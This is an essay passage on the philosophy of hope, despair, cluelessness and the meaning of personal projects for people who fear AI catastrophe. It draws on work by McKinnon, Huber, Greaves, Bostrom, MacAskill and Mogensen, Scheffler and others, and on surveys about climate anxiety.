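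Other philosophers think that what else hope requires is found in the hopeful person herself. Adrienne Martin describes two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, who join an early trial of a drug that will almost certainly not cure them. Bess's hope of being in the lucky 1 percent keeps her going, while Alan puts more energy into preparing for death. Martin thinks Bess treats her desire as a good enough reason to plan for a cure, imagine it and look forward to it. In *Hope as a Source of Grit*, Rioux (2022) also discusses Cheshire Calhoun, who thinks hopeful people have a background sense of a future in which they succeed, and Andrew Chignell, who thinks they attend more to the possibility of success than to its improbability. For Philip Pettit, hope in the full sense means acting as if the outcome might really come about.

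A person could gain any of these without changing her estimate. Whether hope is rational therefore involves separate questions. Her estimate should follow the evidence, but she can judge what she imagines, attends to and plans for partly by whether it helps her.

### Despair as a mistaken belief

McKinnon, in *Climate Change*, says that people hope for an outcome only if they think it is possible, given what they know about the world, and despair when they come to believe it is impossible. McKinnon first describes people who think the outcome is extremely unlikely as pessimists, but then counts them as despairing too, because people who judge something impossible often mean only that it is extremely improbable.

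McKinnon argues against personal despair about climate change, which she traces to two judgements. The first is "whatever I might do will make no difference". She argues that if turning up a thermostat never contributes to climate change, then no other single act by anyone does either. But human acts are changing the climate, so some of them must contribute. A despairing person may reply that their emissions add to the total without making anything perceptibly worse. McKinnon answers with Kagan's argument that a series of small changes with a large result must include at least one that makes a difference. Any person's emissions might be the ones that do. She claims only that this is possible, not that it is likely, and she thinks uncertainty is enough for hope.

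The other judgement is "I am unable to make any difference". McKinnon borrows a test from the philosopher David Estlund, who says that a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. Someone who can't bring herself to drive less may therefore be able to do it but unwilling. She can't excuse herself by appealing to human nature, because if selfishness doesn't excuse one person, it still doesn't excuse that person when everyone else is just as selfish.

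McKinnon accepts that nobody can stop climate change alone, and that anyone who has made this her personal goal should despair of achieving it. The same applies to a researcher whose goal is to save humanity by herself.

The thermostat argument is weaker for alignment, because it starts from the known fact that people are changing the climate, whereas nobody knows whether any amount of research would solve alignment. A researcher can conclude only that if enough work would succeed, some contribution would matter. The argument applies better to the people building dangerous systems. If superintelligence arrives, people will have built it, and those builders can't all say their work had no effect.

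The bare possibility of making a difference is also a weaker argument against despair than McKinnon suggests. In the earlier example, one more year of research had a 1 in 138,000 chance of making the difference. McKinnon counts a researcher as despairing whether she thinks her work can't matter or thinks it extremely unlikely to matter, but at those odds only the first belief is false. The better reply to a researcher who holds the second is that even this chance is worth having because so much is at stake.

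People who don't contribute in a particular way are sometimes unable to, rather than unwilling. Almost anyone who tries can use less energy, but many people lack the training for alignment research and couldn't acquire it in the time they expect to have left. They may be right to despair of contributing in that way, but they can still vote, donate or turn down a job.

The largest difference between climate change and AI alignment is that emissions add up. Dout and Obst point out in *Individual Responsibility and the Ethics of Hoping* that people can always limit dangerous climate change, because a warmer future may still be less warm than it would have been. Someone who gives up on limiting warming to 1.5°C can hope for 2°C, and then for 2.5°C. A technical solution to alignment, by contrast, may come all at once or not at all. The AI pessimist can hope to improve the odds, but she can never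 observe that she did.

She can also hope that a catastrophe comes later. With about 8 billion people alive, each month of delay adds nearly 700 million years of life in total. Even someone who had despaired of alignment could reasonably hope for that.

### Three kinds of despair

Jakob Huber, in *Hope from Despair* (2023), adds two conditions to the standard account. According to Nguyen's summary, Huber thinks a hopeful person must also be able to see a way for the outcome to come about, and must regard it as a genuine possibility. Someone who wants the outcome and believes it possible, but can't see such a way, is in despair. Huber distinguishes three kinds:

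- Episodic despair is temporary and leaves room for hope to return.
- Fundamental despair is a general sense that nothing one does makes any difference and that the future is closed.
- Resignative despair is wanting an outcome while believing it impossible.

Huber defends only episodic despair, and only as far as it helps people hope well. It can protect them from wishful thinking, from complacent trust that some technology will solve everything, and from fixation on one goal at the expense of others. He rejects the other two kinds because he thinks they weaken the will and lead to inaction.

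Episodic despair could help an alignment researcher. If she loses faith in her favourite method for a few months, she may drop it sooner and find a better one. Resignative despair is less damaging than Huber suggests if its object is narrow enough. Someone who despairs of alignment may still hope for a ban on superintelligence, and her despair could move her to campaign for one.

Huber's requirement that a hopeful person see a way to the outcome they hope for doesn't suit AI well. Jeffrey Ladish advised people to play to their outs, meaning to pursue whatever could still lead to success. He knew of no outs himself but kept looking. By Huber's definition he may have been in despair, yet he hadn't given up. Huber could reply that Ladish saw a way of finding a way. But nobody can describe the route to a discovery before someone makes it, so a strict reading of the requirement would rule out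 hope for much ordinary research.

### When despair fits the situation

Nguyen argues, against McKinnon and Huber, that even fundamental despair about climate change can be rational. On a widely held view, emotions can fit or fail to fit a situation, as anger fits an injustice. People in despair see themselves as lacking agency in a situation, meaning the power to affect what happens. Nguyen grants that one person's emissions make a difference, but holds that the person's agency is still damaged.

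Nguyen takes the reasons largely from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. A flight from Edinburgh to Berlin may harm people on a Pacific island, perhaps generations from now, and the passenger can't know whom or when. The numbers are also too large to think about clearly, since nobody knows how to weigh eating a slice of cheese against deaths from heat. People can therefore easily deceive themselves about what they are doing, and their institutions handle the problem no better.

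Critics reply that despair is useless because it makes people give up. Nguyen grants this for the sake of argument but draws on Amia Srinivasan's work on anger, which distinguishes whether an emotion fits the situation from whether it helps. Srinivasan sees no general reason why usefulness should always take priority. On this view, a person who knew all the facts about the climate and felt no despair would be missing something. Telling activists to stay hopeful also forces them to choose between responding to the world as it is and being effective. Nguyen's example is a climate scientist who grows more desperate each year but must sound calm, because politicians would otherwise dismiss her as alarmist. A pessimist who briefs politicians about AI could easily be in the same position.

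The argument is persuasive about frustration and grief but weaker about fundamental despair, which includes the sense that nothing one does makes any difference. If a person's acts make a difference, as Nguyen grants, that sense is false. A person could recognise everything that undermines her agency without feeling that way.

The description of damaged agency also applies only partly to AI. An engineer's work may have effects within a few years, and a catastrophe would reach her own family as well as strangers. Most people lack power over AI mainly because a few companies and governments hold so much of it. Feeling powerless therefore fits an ordinary voter's position much better than that of a chief scientist who could help stop a dangerous project.

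Nguyen then questions whether despair is useless. In the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising of 1943, Jewish fighters resisted the Nazis with no prospect of victory, and Nguyen suspects that despair gave some of them their courage. If so, despair doesn't always make people passive. But these fighters may have despaired of surviving while still hoping to choose how they died, or to be remembered, in which case the example doesn't show that people keep working towards the very thing they despair of. McKinnon mentions a clearer case, in which someone despairs of a goal but pursues it because she promised a loved one, now dead, that she would never give up.

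Nguyen also thinks despair can free people to do radical things that look absurd to others. Applying this lesson to AI is dangerous, because the fighters in Warsaw expected to die whatever they did, while a pessimist who gives humanity a 10 percent chance of survival could lower that chance by acting recklessly.

Dout and Obst look for a duty that doesn't depend on feelings. After one of them gave a talk, a listener said they didn't worry about their emissions because thinking about them was "just too depressing". If the thought is that painful, perhaps morality can't demand any action that requires it. Dout and Obst answer that it is wrong to live this way, because citizens have to take over when their institutions fail. But they ask people only to act in hope, which means acting as they should if a better future were possible, even if they doubt it will come. A pessimist can do this without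 making herself feel hopeful. It gives her little guidance, though, since she already believes survival is possible and needs to know how much to do about it.

### Believing that one will succeed

Hope sometimes improves the odds directly. In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, the American philosopher William James imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a terrible leap. He has never made one like it and has no evidence that he can. If he trusts himself, his feet will be steady, but if he hesitates until he is exhausted and trembling, he will fall. James concluded that in such cases it is wise to believe what one needs to be true.

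Suppose a climber has a 60 percent chance of landing a jump safely if he is confident and a 30 percent chance if he is doubtful. He then has an excellent reason to become confident if he can. But his evidence would still support only a 60 percent chance, so firmly believing he will make it would go beyond the evidence, even though the belief would help him.

A researcher's belief that humanity will survive doesn't make an alignment method any more likely to work, except by keeping her working on it. Belief can have a more direct effect where people depend on each other. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), James described how a few robbers can loot a train full of passengers because each passenger fears being shot before anyone else joins in resisting. If each believed that all the others would rise with him, they would rise, and nobody would attempt such a robbery. Companies in an assurance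 game are in a similar position. But the passengers need to trust one another, and a passenger who is only privately optimistic about the outcome could rise alone and be shot.

Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, examine belief in success at goals that take years rather than seconds. They think people who abandon a difficult goal have often lost confidence rather than willpower. A doctoral student gets a poor grade, misses deadlines and waits months for her advisers' comments. Each setback is some evidence that she will fail. If she switched to law school as soon as her prospects there looked better, she could hardly ever finish anything difficult.

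Their solution depends on how much evidence a person should require before she changes her mind. They argue that the evidence often leaves room for more than one reasonable standard, and that a person may have one that protects her from giving up too soon. Once she has committed to a goal, she can therefore reasonably demand stronger evidence than an impartial observer would before concluding that she will fail.

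Morton and Paul prefer to put this in terms of belief, but probabilities show roughly how far reasonable estimates can differ. Suppose a researcher gives her project a 30 percent chance of success, and then three experiments fail. If each failure is 1.2 times as likely in a project that will fail as in one that will succeed, her estimate should fall to about 20 percent. If each is three times as likely, it should fall below 2 percent. When nobody knows how strongly a failed experiment counts against success, it may be reasonable for her to stay nearer to 20 percent.

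The permission has limits:

- She can't ignore bad news. She should use it to change her methods and keep track of it, and if it keeps mounting she should lower her confidence sharply.
- Commitment doesn't change the meaning of evidence she already had. A man who has never run a mile in under ten minutes can't make it reasonable to expect a career as a world-class runner by resolving to have one.
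- It may not apply to people who can't afford to fail. A student from a poor family who persists with a course and fails it could lose his funding and have to leave college.

In *Is Grit Irrational for Akratic Agents?*, Radoilska (2023) disputes the last limit. She discusses people with addictions, whose past failures give them plenty of reason to expect to fail again. She argues that they give this evidence too much weight and need more resilience to get out of their situation.

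### The student and the gambler

*No Grit without Freedom* (Marušić 2022) raises deeper objections. Since commitment doesn't change how a person should read her old evidence, only evidence she hasn't yet considered leaves room for grit. The less thought she gives a project before committing to it, the more room she has to be resilient afterwards, which seems the wrong way round. She would also struggle to explain herself to a careers adviser who asks why she will succeed where many others have failed. She can't answer that she has committed herself, because that is no evidence of success.

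Marušić compares a student who keeps trying to publish in a leading journal with a gambler who keeps trying to win a jackpot. Even if their odds are similar, only the student's continued confidence seems reasonable. He explains the difference by how much the result is up to each of them. Nothing the gambler does after inserting the coin affects the machine, while the student can learn from a rejection and write a better paper. To the extent that success depends on her, she has to decide what to do as well as predict whether she will succeed.

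An alignment researcher is in both positions at once. She can reasonably be slow to conclude that she will fail to finish a study, because finishing it depends largely on her. But she has little more right than the gambler to resilient optimism about humanity's survival, which hardly depends on her. This is true even though experts disagree so widely about the risk that a broad range of estimates may be reasonable.

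The researcher also doesn't need that optimism. Her reason to continue depends on how much her work improves the odds, not on how good they are. Morton and Paul want to protect confidence because people without it can find it irrational to continue, but the belief she needs to protect from passing discouragement is that her work is useful. She should still let evidence change that belief, since a harmful project would also feel useful to her.

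Together, the heads of the leading AI companies have much more influence than any single researcher. When one of them gives the probability that AI will kill everyone, he is partly predicting what he and a few others will decide. By Marušić's reasoning, he can't treat that part of his estimate as a mere forecast.

### Hope without raised confidence

Rioux thinks people can also persevere with no more confidence than an observer would have. In one of her examples, Gabriel and Jules have each spent two years on a first novel, and the same six publishers have rejected both books. They want success equally and agree that it is unlikely. Jules gives up and looks for other work, while Gabriel keeps revising and submitting. Rioux argues that both can be rational, because they weigh a great but unlikely success against a safer, fairly good result differently. Gabriel's hope directs his attention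 to how good success would be, so he gives the best case more weight.

She uses a theory by Lara Buchak in which a person's attitude to risk changes the weight that a probability p receives. Suppose persevering has a one in four chance of success, worth 100, a one in four chance of leaving the writer poor, worth 20, and an even chance of leaving him very poor, worth 0. The value of persevering starts from the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the chance of doing at least that well:

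Value of persevering = 0 + r(½) × 20 + r(¼) × 80

Here r(p) is the weight given to the probability p. If giving up guarantees a job worth 35, the best choice depends on that weight.

| Attitude to risk | r(p) | Value of persevering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | p | 30 | Give up |
| Cautious | p² | 10 | Give up |
| Hopeful | √p | 54 | Persevere |

These attitudes would also matter in the earlier example, in which an effort requires a sacrifice of 0.5 units and raises the chance of survival, worth 100 units, from 10 to 11 percent. The effort has a net value of 0.5 to a neutral person, about 1 to a hopeful person and −0.3 to a cautious person. But if survival is all that matters, putting extra weight on the best case never changes which project offers the better chance of survival, only how much a person should sacrifice for it. If her effort doesn't raise that chance at all,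 being hopeful can't give it any value.

Calhoun worries that people who focus on the outcome they hope for will miss evidence that they should stop. Rioux replies that they can think less about the odds and still notice when the odds change, though not everyone can manage it. She also accepts that when the odds are very low, giving up is often better even for a hopeful person.

Morton and Paul are more sceptical of hope. They compare someone who believes she will probably fail, but reasons as if she won't, to a firm that keeps two sets of books. They find hope easiest to justify when people have no good alternatives, as in serious illness or unjust imprisonment. A pessimist has no alternative to living on a threatened planet, but she could choose another career. Hope may therefore be a good way to live with the danger, but not a good enough reason to spend her working life on it.

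Rioux similarly distinguishes practical hope, which aims at something a person can bring about, from idle hope for an outcome she can't influence. A researcher's hope of finishing a method is practical. Most people's hope that humanity will survive is closer to Bess's hope that the drug will work, which can help her live well but can't make the drug more effective.

### Expecting the worst and staying committed

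Mara van der Lugt, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, doubts that people need to expect success. In *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025), which is mainly about climate change, she argues that crude optimism has become a vice and that pessimism is compatible with hope and activism. She rejects fatalism and resignation that conveniently excuses people from acting. A hopeful pessimist expects the worst but knows that the future is uncertain, and works for change because it is right, without counting on any result.

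It isn't easy to tell a hopeful pessimist from someone in despair by their actions. In 1876, Sioux warriors led by Sitting Bull defeated the American army under Custer, though the United States was far too strong for them to win in the end. Nguyen notes that van der Lugt sees Sitting Bull as a hopeful pessimist, but Nguyen thinks some of Sitting Bull's people may have acted out of despair. The battle fits both interpretations, so we can't tell from it which attitude makes people persist.

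Of all these views, van der Lugt's fits the AI case most easily, because it doesn't require a visible way out, confidence in survival or results that accumulate. A hopeful pessimist can decide to carry on without good news, but she still needs rough estimates to choose between research and campaigning, because the view leaves open what to do.

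## Whether believing in catastrophe leads to paralysis

A person can decide to carry on without good news and still end up doing nothing. People call this paralysis whether she can't tell which option is better, thinks morality permits none of them, or knows what to do but lacks the will to do it.

### When nobody can tell which act is better

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people have almost no idea which of their acts will have the best results. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, not knowing that Hitler will be among her descendants.

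Much smaller acts can have effects on this scale. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves describes someone who helps an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, and they delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does is a consequence of the help.

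Such effects don't fade with time, because the number of changed lives grows with each generation. They don't cancel out either. If an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will typically end up about 80 units from zero, which could easily outweigh the value of one safe crossing. Greaves therefore accepts that nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that helping will in fact turn out better.

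A person choosing by expected value can help an old lady up from the pavement without being confident that the long-run effects will be good. Helping her might lead to a dictator in the twenty-second century, but it is equally plausible that leaving her there would. These possibilities cancel in the calculation, though the real effects won't, so the choice depends on the foreseeable benefit of helping.

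Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no evidence to favour any of them. The principle can contradict itself. If someone knows only that a book's cover has a single colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves replies that the principle needs limits but people can't do without it. For example, researchers who use a medical trial to estimate how likely a drug is to help have to start from some neutral assumption.

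Her reply works for the old lady, but Greaves thinks other cases present a real problem, which she calls complex cluelessness. In these cases, there are specific reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects, specific reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is paying for bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which also changes population size, and there are serious arguments both that this change is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel.

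### The dispute over slowing AI

Campaigning for a pause in AI development fits this description well. A pause would give alignment researchers more time, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways it could backfire. Developers might continue in secret or move to less careful countries. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when it ended. If a pause came too early, people might be less willing to accept one later.

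Bostrom also questions whether delay is good in itself. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive will otherwise die of something else. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean living about 1,400 more years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it now then gives people a longer expected life than never launching it if:

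(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

When Bostrom's model includes safety research, waiting is often worthwhile, usually for months or a few years. In many versions of the model, developers should reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely, because they can learn most from studying the real system. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a system worth studying this way might already be able to take over.

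The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who opposes the race to superintelligence, finds Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people generally have more to gain from an early launch. But Häggström was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, where he says he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

How much a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile depends on whose interests count. Suppose catastrophe is 50 percent likely, and that a good outcome would save everyone then alive from ordinary death. Bostrom puts ordinary deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. A year's delay would then save more of the people alive today only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who also cares about future generations could accept the delay for a much smaller reduction. Bostrom says his models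 don't settle what policy should be.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Suppose a pessimist thinks a pause would raise the chance of survival by four percentage points if it works and lower it by three if it backfires. She puts the chance of backfiring between 30 and 70 percent and can't narrow it further. Instead of campaigning for a pause, she could help develop tools for checking whether companies are keeping to one, which she expects to add half a point whether a pause would work or backfire. The table gives the expected change in the chance of survival, assuming for simplicity that her campaign would bring about the pause.

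| | If a pause is 30% likely to backfire | If it is 70% likely to backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for a pause | +1.9 points | −0.9 points |
| Develop the tools | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Greaves considers several rules for choosing with a range of probabilities like this. A liberal rule permits any option unless another is better on every estimate in the range. It permits campaigning and developing the tools but excludes doing nothing, because developing the tools is always better. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no other is better on any estimate, which here excludes all three. Under the rule that Greaves thinks best captures the discomfort of such choices, it is indeterminate whether campaigning is permissible, and likewise for developing the tools, but doing nothing is definitely wrong.

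Being clueless about a pause therefore doesn't make the pessimist clueless about everything. She can look for an option that does some good across the whole range. She can also look for evidence on whether a pause is more than 57 percent likely to backfire, since that is where campaigning starts to do harm. The tools might have hidden drawbacks too. If a company could use them to spy on its rivals, for example, the half point would also be in doubt.

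A sceptic would tell the pessimist to pick the probability that seems most reasonable and act on it. Greaves admits that this may be the right answer. She points out that choosing a degree, taking a job or giving up caffeine raises the same difficulty, yet most people manage to decide. She regards someone who freezes whenever the arguments are inconclusive as having something close to an illness. The comparison with everyday decisions is less reassuring when a mistake might be irreversible. The pessimist then has more reason to wait for evidence, but AI companies may not wait.

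### When every option seems forbidden

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) claim that cluelessness, usually presented as a problem for people who judge acts only by their results, is a worse problem for everyone else. Most people who reject this way of judging acts think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that the reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to give someone an equal benefit. These beliefs explain why a driver may not run over one person on a narrow track to save five others from drowning.

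Suppose a sealed box holds a pair of enchanted dice. If you shake it, you get a dollar, but you also save somebody's life if the total is below average and kill somebody if it isn't. If, as is commonly believed, possibly saving a life doesn't make up for possibly taking one, you should leave the box alone.

Driving to the supermarket slightly changes the traffic, and so may change which children other people conceive. Some of those children will grow up to cause fatal accidents, and others will prevent them. Suppose a harm you cause counts as −2, a harm you allow as −1, and a benefit as +1 whether you cause it or allow it. An unforeseeable effect that is equally likely to be a harm or a benefit is then worth −0.5 on average if you drive and 0 if you stay at home. Over thousands of such effects, the difference is far greater than the value of the groceries. The same is true of almost anything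 else you could do, so this weighting implies that you should do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen don't recommend paralysis. They think such an absurd conclusion must come from a false premise, and they ask which one. Expecting a catastrophe weakens the argument for paralysis a little, since most of the remote effects will never happen if humanity dies out within ten years. But even a 10 percent chance of many thousands of harms outweighs the benefit of a pint of milk.

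The easiest way to avoid paralysis would be to ignore effects that nobody can foresee, as Lenman recommends, but it is hard to say how unlikely an effect must be before you can ignore it. Suppose pressing a button has a chance of killing one person that is just small enough to ignore. If you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million, you should reconsider, so no single probability can serve as the threshold.

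The driver may do harm even if the damage comes about through other people's choices. An arms dealer who supplies a brutal dictator is surely involved in harming the dictator's victims, even if the dictator could have bought the weapons elsewhere. A long and obscure chain of causes is no excuse either. You have killed a man if you press a button that starts a machine you can't understand, knowing that the machine will kill him.

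*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* suggests that people normally use a narrower idea of causing something. They may blame the arms dealer for a murder, but not every supplier whose goods made it possible. Similarly, a teacher at your mother's school did not cause your birth, even if you would never have been born without that teacher. This seems right, but we still need to explain why the person who shakes the box is more like the arms dealer than the teacher.

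Another reply is that the trip to the supermarket is fair to everyone, because each person is as likely to gain from its remote effects as to lose, and the driver gets her milk. Nobody therefore has grounds to object beforehand. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with the example of an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever stopping would lead to the deaths of more than one patient on board. They think it would be wrong for a town to buy this ambulance, even though it might improve every resident's chance of survival. A reader who thinks the town may buy it can reject the argument at this point.

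A person might also do harm by doing nothing. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you have killed her by staying still. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this case unusual, but add that if the argument doesn't require sitting still, it probably requires something nearly as bad, such as following every impulse and never making a plan.

Their own solution is to work for the long-term future. The argument depends on weighing small benefits now against large harms later, so it loses its force if an act can also be expected to do great good later. Under the argument, a pessimist who works to prevent extinction is therefore one of the few people who may still act. But she may act only for that purpose, since "your every motion must be at the service of posterity".

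An easier option for her is to deny that the stronger reason against doing harm applies to unforeseeable harms that are just as likely to happen if she stays at home. She may then have to say that people can shake the box, but this is much easier to accept than never leaving the house.

Giving harm more weight than benefit can still change her decision when she can identify how her work might do damage. Suppose a safety project has a 60 percent chance of raising the odds of survival by two percentage points and a 40 percent chance of lowering them by two, because AI companies might use its results to build more powerful systems. On average it adds 0.4 points. If she counts harm she causes double, its value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so she should turn it down. This doesn't paralyze her, because she can choose a project with less potential for harm.

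### Fear and the will to act

Most of the evidence on whether fear stops people from acting concerns climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 56 percent agreed that humanity is doomed. More than 45 percent said their feelings about climate change negatively affected their daily lives. Distress was more common among those who thought their government was failing to respond, but a survey like this can't establish whether either caused the other. It also didn't test whether the people who thought humanity was doomed did less about climate change.

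Charles Ogunbode and colleagues surveyed about 12,000 people in 32 countries for a 2022 study. People who were more anxious about the climate reported more environmentally friendly behaviour in 24 of the countries and more activism in 12, but lower wellbeing in 31. Anxiety and action therefore often go together, but these are correlations, and people who care a great deal about the climate may be both more anxious and more active.

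In an experiment published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues randomly assigned more than 59,000 people in 63 countries to one of eleven messages or exercises, or to a control group. A message designed to arouse negative emotions made people more willing to share information about climate change, by about 12 percentage points. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policies the most, but by only 2.6 points. Participants could also do a tedious task to have real trees planted. None of the eleven messages or exercises made people do more of this task, and several made them do less.

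Gloomy messages therefore seem better at getting people to do quick tasks than laborious ones. This suggests that reading about doom may be a poor way for a researcher to motivate herself, although a short experiment can't show how months of dread affect someone who already has a demanding job. The extra reading and writing may also have left some participants with less patience for the task.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a different worry, that talk of extinction makes people overlook the harm AI already does. They ran three online experiments with over 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, using different accounts of the risks, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. Warnings of catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making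 them less concerned about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this doesn't settle whether such warnings draw funding, experts or regulators away from current problems. Because the finding is about concern, it also doesn't show whether frightened people act.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues focus more on action in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Several of them work in advocacy or campaigning, so they know the field but may favour messages they would like to use.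 People who say that a message concerns them may still not act on it.

If their explanation is right, these campaigns fail because most listeners never really take in the danger. A pessimist who thinks about it every day has a different problem, and none of these studies followed such people to see whether their belief made them give up.

A pessimist can look at what drains her motivation, whether or not her despair is justified. Certain defeat isn't always discouraging. People happily play video games in which the enemies grow stronger until the player loses, but those players can see how long they lasted and try to beat their record. An alignment researcher never sees the chance of survival rise, so it may help her to judge a month by something she can see, such as an experiment she finished or a colleague she trained. If she has also lost interest in food, friends and everything else,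 she may be depressed, which a doctor can treat whatever her P(doom) is.

### Constant emergency

Fear can also drive people to work frantically. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, describes people who try to keep the danger constantly in mind, as though living a normal life would mean accepting it. She thinks this does nothing to reduce the danger. She also thinks people deceive themselves if they believe they must be able to fix the problem alone.

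Elmore says that people who join her group often become frustrated with protests, which start small and require a lot of cooperation. They would rather post online and hope to change many minds at once. They move from one short project to the next, and some accuse her of not taking the danger seriously because her strategy spans three to six years. She suspects that many of them repeat a three-year forecast because it tells them how long they have to keep going. Some are so burnt out that they begin to see an advantage in dying.

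Even someone who thinks superintelligence is quite likely to arrive in two years should usually work at a pace she can keep up. Suppose one campaigner works 60 hours a week and burns out after two years, while another works 40 hours a week for six years. If superintelligence doesn't arrive during those six years, the second campaigner does twice as much work. If it arrives at the two-year mark, she does only two thirds as much. Assuming every hour is equally useful, the faster pace is better only if the chance of superintelligence arriving at the two-year mark is above 75 percent.

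The comparison would change if early work were much more valuable than later work, or if the first campaigner could recover after a few months' rest. It also holds only if people can tell in advance what pace they can sustain. Elmore's account comes from her own experience as an organiser, and she has an interest in keeping volunteers. But her campaign depends on trust between people who have worked together before, and someone who leaves after a year can't provide that.

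One reader asked Elmore whether this means giving up on the possibility that superintelligence is less than three years away. She asked in reply whether people who focus on that possibility are really working on it, or panicking and talking themselves out of any work that takes longer. If nothing useful can be done in three years, she thinks they should stop trying and do something slower. Her answer doesn't apply to someone who has a useful short task, such as helping to draft a law already before a legislature. That person has good reason to work long hours until the vote and then take a holiday.

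## Whether personal projects keep their value if humanity may end

A holiday is worth taking even if humanity dies out the following year. The value of planting oaks or spending ten years on a work of history seems to depend more on humanity surviving. In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) asked how much of what people care about depends on others living on after them, which is what he means by "afterlife".

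### The asteroid and the last generation

Suppose you will live a normal life span, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent to this, though they would never experience it. A cancer researcher might well lose interest in her work, because a cure could be decades away and even an immediate one would help people only briefly. Everyone else's death would take away the point of her work in a way that her own would not, since cancer researchers already work happily on cures they don't expect to live to see.

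Part of the horror comes from loved ones dying early. To set this aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for over 25 years. Everyone alive can still grow old, but James describes people as apathetic, losing interest even in sex. Scheffler finds the core of this plausible. He suspects that reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might also mean less to people who knew no one would come after them.

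His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If people knew that humanity would end soon after their own deaths, many of their activities would matter less to them.
2. This would happen even if nobody died early, so it isn't only grief for loved ones.
3. They would see the missing future as a reason to care less. A mineral deficiency might also make them care less, but they wouldn't think it gave them a reason to.
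4. If a drug made them falsely believe in a future, they wouldn't think it had made their activities worthwhile again.
5. They therefore take the value of many activities to depend on whether humanity really goes on.

This conclusion is about what people believe, and they could be wrong. Scheffler thinks they would be right about cancer research and efforts to keep a community or tradition alive. He is less sure about scholarship. A historian who lost interest in Bulgarian military history might be mistaken, or he might have discovered how much the value of his work had always depended on being part of a continuing human history.

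### What people would feel

The first step is a guess about psychology, and James's novel supports it only weakly. The Philosophers' Magazine points out that her hero, Theo, is already bored and numb before the infertility begins. He recovers because he falls in love, without first regaining faith in humanity's future.

Some of the dread in such a world would also be practical, since nobody would be left to care for the last people in old age. Scheffler replies that they would still find the end of humanity catastrophic even if robots could care for them. He also doubts that people would be any more confident in the value of their activities if they had grown up knowing they were the last generation. Both replies are plausible, but they are further guesses.

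The Point discusses the passengers of United Airlines Flight 93, who attacked their hijackers on 11 September 2001 although they expected to die. Things evidently still mattered to them. But they could protect other people by acting, whereas the last generation would have nobody after it to protect. A pessimist about AI is more like the passengers, because she may still be able to help save others as long as catastrophe is likely but not certain.

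### What they would have reason to do

The lectures were published as a book, *Death and the Afterlife*, with replies by other philosophers, including Harry Frankfurt. *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), a set of reading notes, summarises his reply. Frankfurt argues that the value of music and friendship doesn't depend on humanity having a future, and that a researcher could happily look for a cure that would never benefit a later patient. He adds that losing the future might even help people notice what is valuable in itself. According to Oxford University Press' *How the Afterlife Matters*, he thinks painting and novel-writing would keep their importance too. Frankfurt suspects that people need others to be aware of them, now or later. If so, a novelist in an infertile world would still have several decades of readers.

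Susan Wolf agrees with Scheffler that confidence in humanity's future greatly influences how people see their activities. But many artists and scholars hope only to contribute something small to their own generation, and looking after one another would still be worthwhile in a doomed world. She thinks people in such a world would be unhappy but could have meaningful lives. Scheffler's scenes of apathy therefore don't settle whether those lives would be worth less.

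Wolf also takes up a puzzle that Scheffler raises. In the film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe will one day break apart. This is funny because the end is billions of years away. But if the end of humanity next century would make homework pointless, it is hard to see why a later end wouldn't. Scheffler's explanation is that people can't fit such time spans into their thinking about what matters. That explains why people don't worry about the distant end, but it doesn't show that they are right not to.

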